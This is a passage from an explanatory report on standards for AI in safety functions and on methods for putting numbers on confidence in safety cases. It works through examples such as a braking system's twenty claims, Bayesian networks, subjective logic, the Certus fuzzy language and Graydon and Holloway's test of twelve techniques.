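TS 22440 is unfinished too. According to BSI, its draft covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows Part 3, which gives examples, as a committee draft, with comments closed on 11 April 2026. If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer developers of class II systems to a document that hasn't been published yet.

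*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024) builds on ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. Developers must construct an assurance argument for their own project. ISO did not try to write detailed requirements for every case because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly.

In aviation, a 2024 concept paper from EASA gives guidance for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. The guidance is not binding and doesn't address handwritten fuzzy rules. Winther and Fredriksen cite a 2021 standard practice from ASTM, an American standards body, for aircraft functions too complex to assure by design. The practice relies on "run-time assurance", which keeps the complex function within safe limits during flight. European railway engineers are more cautious.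 A draft amendment to their software standard, *Railway Applications*, would add examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical.

The table shows what each document would probably mean for two systems in a safety function, the handwritten braking rules and a neural network that detects pedestrians:

| Document | Standing in December 2026 | Fuzzy braking rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
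| IEC 61508, second edition | In force | The usual software requirements for the SIL | The same requirements, many of which it can't meet |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Awaiting publication | Covered as class I | Needs TS 22440 if class II, outside the scope if class III |
| TR 5469 | Published, advice only | Existing standards are enough | Extra methods if class II, none known if class III |
| TS 22440 | Draft | Little beyond the third edition | Supplies the extra requirements for class II |
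| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | ISO 26262 may be enough for the AI technology | Assurance argument for the project, including data and checks in service |
| EASA concept paper | Published, advice only | Not covered | Guidance if it assists or teams with people |
| ASTM standard practice | Published | Run-time limits on its behaviour | Run-time limits on its behaviour |

A document can be "in force" here without being required by law. Standards become binding when a law, regulator or contract refers to them. But Ladkin notes that courts take even purely advisory IEC documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) warns that there are no generally agreed norms for using AI safely, and that following its guidance may not be enough to comply fully with the law. Where recognised standards are missing,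 British regulators allow developers to argue from first principles that a system is safe.

A favourable class can also make a system seem safer than it is. The fuzzy braking rules would probably count as class I, yet without a monitor the car hits the obstacle even when every component works. Under the road-vehicle standards, that crash is due to a shortcoming of the intended function rather than a malfunction. A team could miss this shortcoming if it applied ISO 26262 because the technology was simple and skipped the questions in ISO 21448.

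## Putting numbers on confidence in the safety case

A safety case is itself an uncertain inference, because its evidence doesn't fully establish its conclusion. The boiler-room controller infers from two sensor readings that there is probably a leak, then decides whether to close the valve. An assessor similarly infers from test reports, proofs and reviews that the controller is probably safe enough, then decides whether to release it. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to put a number on the assessor's confidence, mostly with the same methods that run inside the systems.

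Putting a number on confidence matters more when the system is approximate. Much of the evidence that a valve opens at a stated pressure comes from direct measurement. The case for a camera network rests on a miss rate estimated from a sample, an assumption about how misses cluster, and a judgement that the test roads resemble real ones. Each of these can be somewhat wrong, and the doubts accumulate.

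### Twenty claims at 0.99

Suppose the safety case for an automatic braking system rests on 20 claims, such as "the brakes respond within 0.2 seconds" and "the network cannot overwrite the monitor's memory". All 20 must be true, and an assessor is 99 percent confident of each. If the claims are independent, the assessor can be only about 82 percent confident (0.99<sup>20</sup>) that all of them are true, which leaves a nearly one in five chance that at least one is false. To be 99 percent confident in the whole case, the assessor would need to be 99.95 percent confident of each claim.

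Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, met the same difficulty in a much smaller argument, that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its AI model offline within seven days. With seven components, 0.95 confidence in the whole argument required about 0.993 confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues thought that level of confidence would be extremely difficult to reach for any component.

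The missing 0.18 in the braking case is not the probability of an accident, since a false claim may do little harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that connects the two:

overall risk = P × (risk if the case is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong),

where P is the confidence in the case. Suppose the braking system fails dangerously once in a million hours if the case is right and once in 1,000 hours if it is wrong. With P at 0.82, the expected rate is about once in 5,500 hours. Almost all of that comes from the chance that the case is wrong, so further work to improve the one-in-a-million figure would achieve nothing.

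### Dependence, gaps and contrary evidence

When all 20 claims have to be true, assuming they are independent is fairly harmless, because dependence does not change the 0.82 much. If one mistake, such as a faulty simulator, would make all 20 false together and nothing else could make any of them false, the figure rises to 0.99. If no two claims can be false at once, it falls to 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.80.

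Assuming independence is dangerous when several pieces of evidence support the same claim. Suppose testing alone leaves a 10 percent doubt about whether a program is free of a certain fault, and a code review alone leaves the same doubt. Multiplying the two gives 1 percent. But if the testers and reviewers worked from the same mistaken specification, the doubt may still be 10 percent. The same error occurs when the boiler-room controller counts two silent sensors on one sampling line as separate evidence.

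The calculation also leaves out any claim that nobody wrote down. The team might list 20 true claims and forget wet roads. If the assessor is only 90 percent confident that the list is complete, the 0.82 falls to 0.74, but the 90 percent is a guess about what the team failed to think of.

Contrary evidence should sharply lower confidence in the case. Suppose a test fails in a way that is 20 times as likely if a particular claim is false as if it is true. The odds on that claim fall from 99:1 to 99:20, which is a confidence of 0.83, and confidence in the whole case falls to 0.69. If the assessor had averaged the 20 claims instead of multiplying them, the result would have fallen only from 0.99 to 0.98.

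### DATUM and Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent connections between claims if somebody knows about them and draws them. In the DATUM project, funded in 1993, Lloyd's Register and university researchers worked to combine test results with other evidence, such as the developers' competence. Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues (1998) report in *Assessing Dependability of Safety Critical Systems using Diverse Evidence* that the team compared Bayesian probability with belief functions, fuzzy sets and possibility theory. Belief functions appealed to the team because they seemed able to handle very weak evidence, but the team rejected them because they could not account for dependence between bodies of evidence. In safety work, ignoring that dependence creates a serious danger of over-optimism.

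That objection is a fair one against Dempster's rule in its original form. Bayes' rule gives equally over-optimistic results when the analyst wrongly assumes independence, but a Bayesian network gives the analyst an obvious way to represent the dependence.

Fenton and colleagues saw the main benefit as making assumptions visible so that others could audit them. Assessors at Lloyd's Register refined and improved the safety case while describing their reasoning as networks. The paper's own example includes a table of 27 probabilities for a program's reliability, given its number of faults and how heavily people use it. Under heavy use, the table makes high reliability more likely with a medium number of faults (0.3) than with few (0.2). This is presumably a mistake, and readers can find it quickly because the paper prints the numbers.

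Bloomfield and Rushby use a network to look for weaknesses in a claim that software is correct because it passed its tests. With their invented inputs, incorrect software has a 0.33 probability of passing, partly because the test oracle is poor, so a pass raises confidence in the software only from 0.985 to 0.995. If the developers must first show that the specification is testable, which should improve the oracle, that probability falls to 0.13.

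### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed from ideas close to belief functions, divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations in favour of the claim and s against it, the usual formulas are

- belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) applies its method to a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. A trial with 23 cones found and one missed would give a belief of 0.885, a disbelief of 0.038 and an uncertainty of 0.077. The uncertainty is higher in the smaller trial because there is less evidence, which a single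 probability would not show.

However, the 0.956 is close to the share of cones the network found, and the safety case needs confidence in a claim about that share. An assessor who treats the cones as independent and starts with no view about the detection rate could be about 93 percent confident that the network finds at least 95 percent of cones, but less than 0.1 percent confident that it finds at least 97 percent. The belief would be 0.956 whichever claim the safety case required. The tiny uncertainty also reflects only the number of cones, so the researchers added more uncertainty by hand in case the test images were poor.

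Herd and Heinemann then update the opinion while the system is in use. Confidence grows gradually while the network performs well, and drops at once when the network misses too large a share of the nearby cones. They depart from Bayes' rule to get this quick response. But they tried the method in a simulator, which, unlike a real car, has a record of where every cone is.

### Confidence in words

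Few assessors can say why their confidence in a claim is 0.93 and not 0.94. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) presents a small programming language that lets assessors say "high" or "very low" instead. Each term is a fuzzy set. In one illustration, values from 0.6 to 0.8 fit "high" completely, and values down to 0.5 or up to 0.9 fit it partly. The user writes a rule for each step of the argument. In an adaptive cruise control example, one rule caps confidence from inspecting the source code at "high", however good the inspection was, because inspection alone can't justify more.

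Anybody can read such a rule and dispute it, which is harder with a formula for combining belief functions. But the words still stand for numbers that somebody chose. Kabir and Papadopoulos, in *A review of applications of fuzzy sets to safety and reliability engineering*, describe similar scales for judging how likely components are to fail when data are scarce, and warn that results may vary from user to user. On a scale they reproduce, "high" starts at 0.65 and peaks at 0.8, so a value of 0.65 is not "high" at all, although it is completely "high" in the Certus illustration.

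Words such as "high" are also too coarse for a long argument. Twenty independent claims, each with a probability of 0.8, would all count as "high", but the probability that all are true is about 0.01. A rule that gives the conclusion the lowest confidence level among its supporting claims would still make it "high".

Certus has a built-in rule called FUSE, which scores the terms from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", averages the scores and rounds down. Nineteen claims rated "certain" and one rated "zero" average 5.7, which becomes 5, or "very high". A user can write a stricter rule, but first has to notice that a high average can include a claim rated "zero". Diemert and Weber say that studies are still needed to determine whether Certus gives trustworthy results.

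### Counting the doubts

Other researchers count defeaters instead of estimating probabilities. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim or its support might fail. If developers have identified four defeaters and eliminated three, their confidence is "3 of 4". *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto for their approach to safety cases, also ties confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters that developers have dealt with.

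Graydon objects in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that "3 of 4" is meaningful only if no other important defeaters exist. To judge that, a reader must know what the four are, or how thoroughly suitable people searched for more. Suppose one team thinks of brake delay, sensor error and processor faults, deals with all three and reports 3 of 3. A more careful team also thinks of wet roads, can't resolve that one and reports 3 of 4. The second team gets the worse score even though it knows more about its system.

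The list of defeaters is therefore more useful than the count. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for including each defeater, and especially the reason for dismissing one, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. It also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour.

### Twelve techniques tested

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examined 12 techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related theories, and one used weighted averages. Many of the inventors had supported their technique with a single example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then varied them while keeping the inventors' weights and formulas. Nine techniques gave implausible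 results. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example unsuitable for the purpose.

One technique based on belief functions gave a confidence of 0.801 to an argument that a system's developers had dealt with 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence about one hazard so that it weighed heavily against safety, and the figure fell only to 0.765. They then described 19 of the other hazards as one large hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the figure fell to 0.079. Six of the 12 techniques let good evidence hide missing or contrary evidence, as FUSE does, and three were sensitive to how the analyst divided the hazards.

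A technique based on Bayesian networks had the opposite fault, because it barely responded to an important input. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90 to 86 percent.

Two techniques came with data from people. For one, 31 master's students graded steps in arguments. The technique's answers differed from the students' grades by about as much as a student's own grades differed when grading the same step twice. This is encouraging, but the inventors had also used the students' grades to set the technique's parameters. For the other, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, but their agreement doesn't show that it would. Graydon and Holloway concluded that there was no plausible justification for relying on any of the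 techniques when deciding which critical systems to deploy.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that most of these failures come from using one calculation for too many purposes. In their approach, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then search for and resolve defeaters, and only then assign probabilities. They would reject a claim with strong evidence against it before the calculation, so 20 better claims could not hide it. Their formulas also multiply the result by the confidence that the list of hazards is complete. In the Bayesian-network example, a confidence of 0.1 percent in the list would reduce the result from 90 percent to 0.09 percent.

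They have also changed how they combine claims. Their earlier methods multiplied the confidences or added up the doubts at every step, which gave very low figures for any large argument. They now choose a formula according to why a step has several claims. For three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the choice makes a great difference:

| Relation between the claims | Formula | Confidence |
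|---|---|---|
| All needed, worst possible dependence | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the ones before | Multiply conditional confidences (0.9, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| All address the same doubts, complete overlap | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| All address the same doubts, independent | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

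The reply deals well with the extreme counterexamples but is less convincing about a claim that assessors accept with some unease. If one of the 20 braking claims has fallen to 0.83 and the assessors still judge it true, the average is 0.98. Anyone who looks at that claim can see that it is weak, but it barely changes the final figure. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping the older, more pessimistic formulas as a supplementary check, which would help here.

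Averaging can also measure something other than what the assessor intended. Suppose the 20 claims concern 20 kinds of road, each with an equal share of the risk. The average of 0.99 is then the probability that the car brakes safely on whichever kind it drives on next. The 0.82 is the probability that it brakes safely on all 20, and a car in service for years will probably drive on them all.

In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis gives 90 percent. If the two are independent, multiplying the doubts of 5 and 10 percent leaves 0.5 percent doubt, or 99.5 percent confidence. They then multiply this by a 90 percent confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent, and get 89.5 percent. This is less than testing gave alone, although finding out that the analysis adds nothing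 should not weaken the tests. Using the 95 percent from testing when the methods are not independent would give about 99 percent overall.

### Finding weak points and comparing designs

Rough numbers can still show where more work would help. Suppose 19 of the braking claims each have a confidence of 0.99 and the last has 0.9, so the product is 0.74. Raising the last claim to 0.99 increases the product to 0.82, while removing all doubt from one of the others increases it only to 0.75. The weakest claim would remain the best one to work on even if the assessor's estimates were somewhat off.

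Comparing two designs works similarly, as long as the same people assess both and divide the argument the same way. Otherwise, the comparison may reflect only how each team grouped its hazards. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the Assurance 2.0 approach, recommends numbers for these two purposes but says assessors do not use them for overall decisions.

### Can the number justify a release?

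A release decision needs a confidence figure that is right in absolute terms, and the inputs are rarely good enough to produce one. Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs more reproducible by having language models act as a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities. But reproducible estimates aren't necessarily accurate. Graydon and Holloway point out that a technique that always reported "medium" confidence would be perfectly repeatable. They would want evidence that different sound arguments for the same system get similar figures, and that systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. The second is hard to test because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

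Nobody has settled how much confidence is enough, either. Graydon and Holloway found that few of the techniques came with a rule for turning confidence into a decision. The risk formula offers one way to set a threshold. If the braking system fails once in 1,000 hours when its safety case is wrong, keeping that part of the risk below one failure in a million hours requires a confidence of at least 0.999. With 20 independent claims, each would need a confidence of about 0.99995, which an assessor can't reliably distinguish from 0.999 by judgment.

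Refusing to use numbers can also be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the words "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. But they also cite the Challenger space shuttle, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about how its seals would perform in the cold. An assessor who reports a confidence of 0.82 should therefore list the doubts behind it. If a doubt like the engineers' concern about the seals is unresolved, the assessor should treat it as a reason to hold the system back, whatever the overall number is.

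A number is best used inside the claim, where evidence can support it directly. For example, a long enough run of tests without a failure can support the claim "the system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands". Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish this kind of probability from an assessor's confidence in the whole argument. A regulator can base part of a release decision on the failure probability, within the limits of statistical testing.
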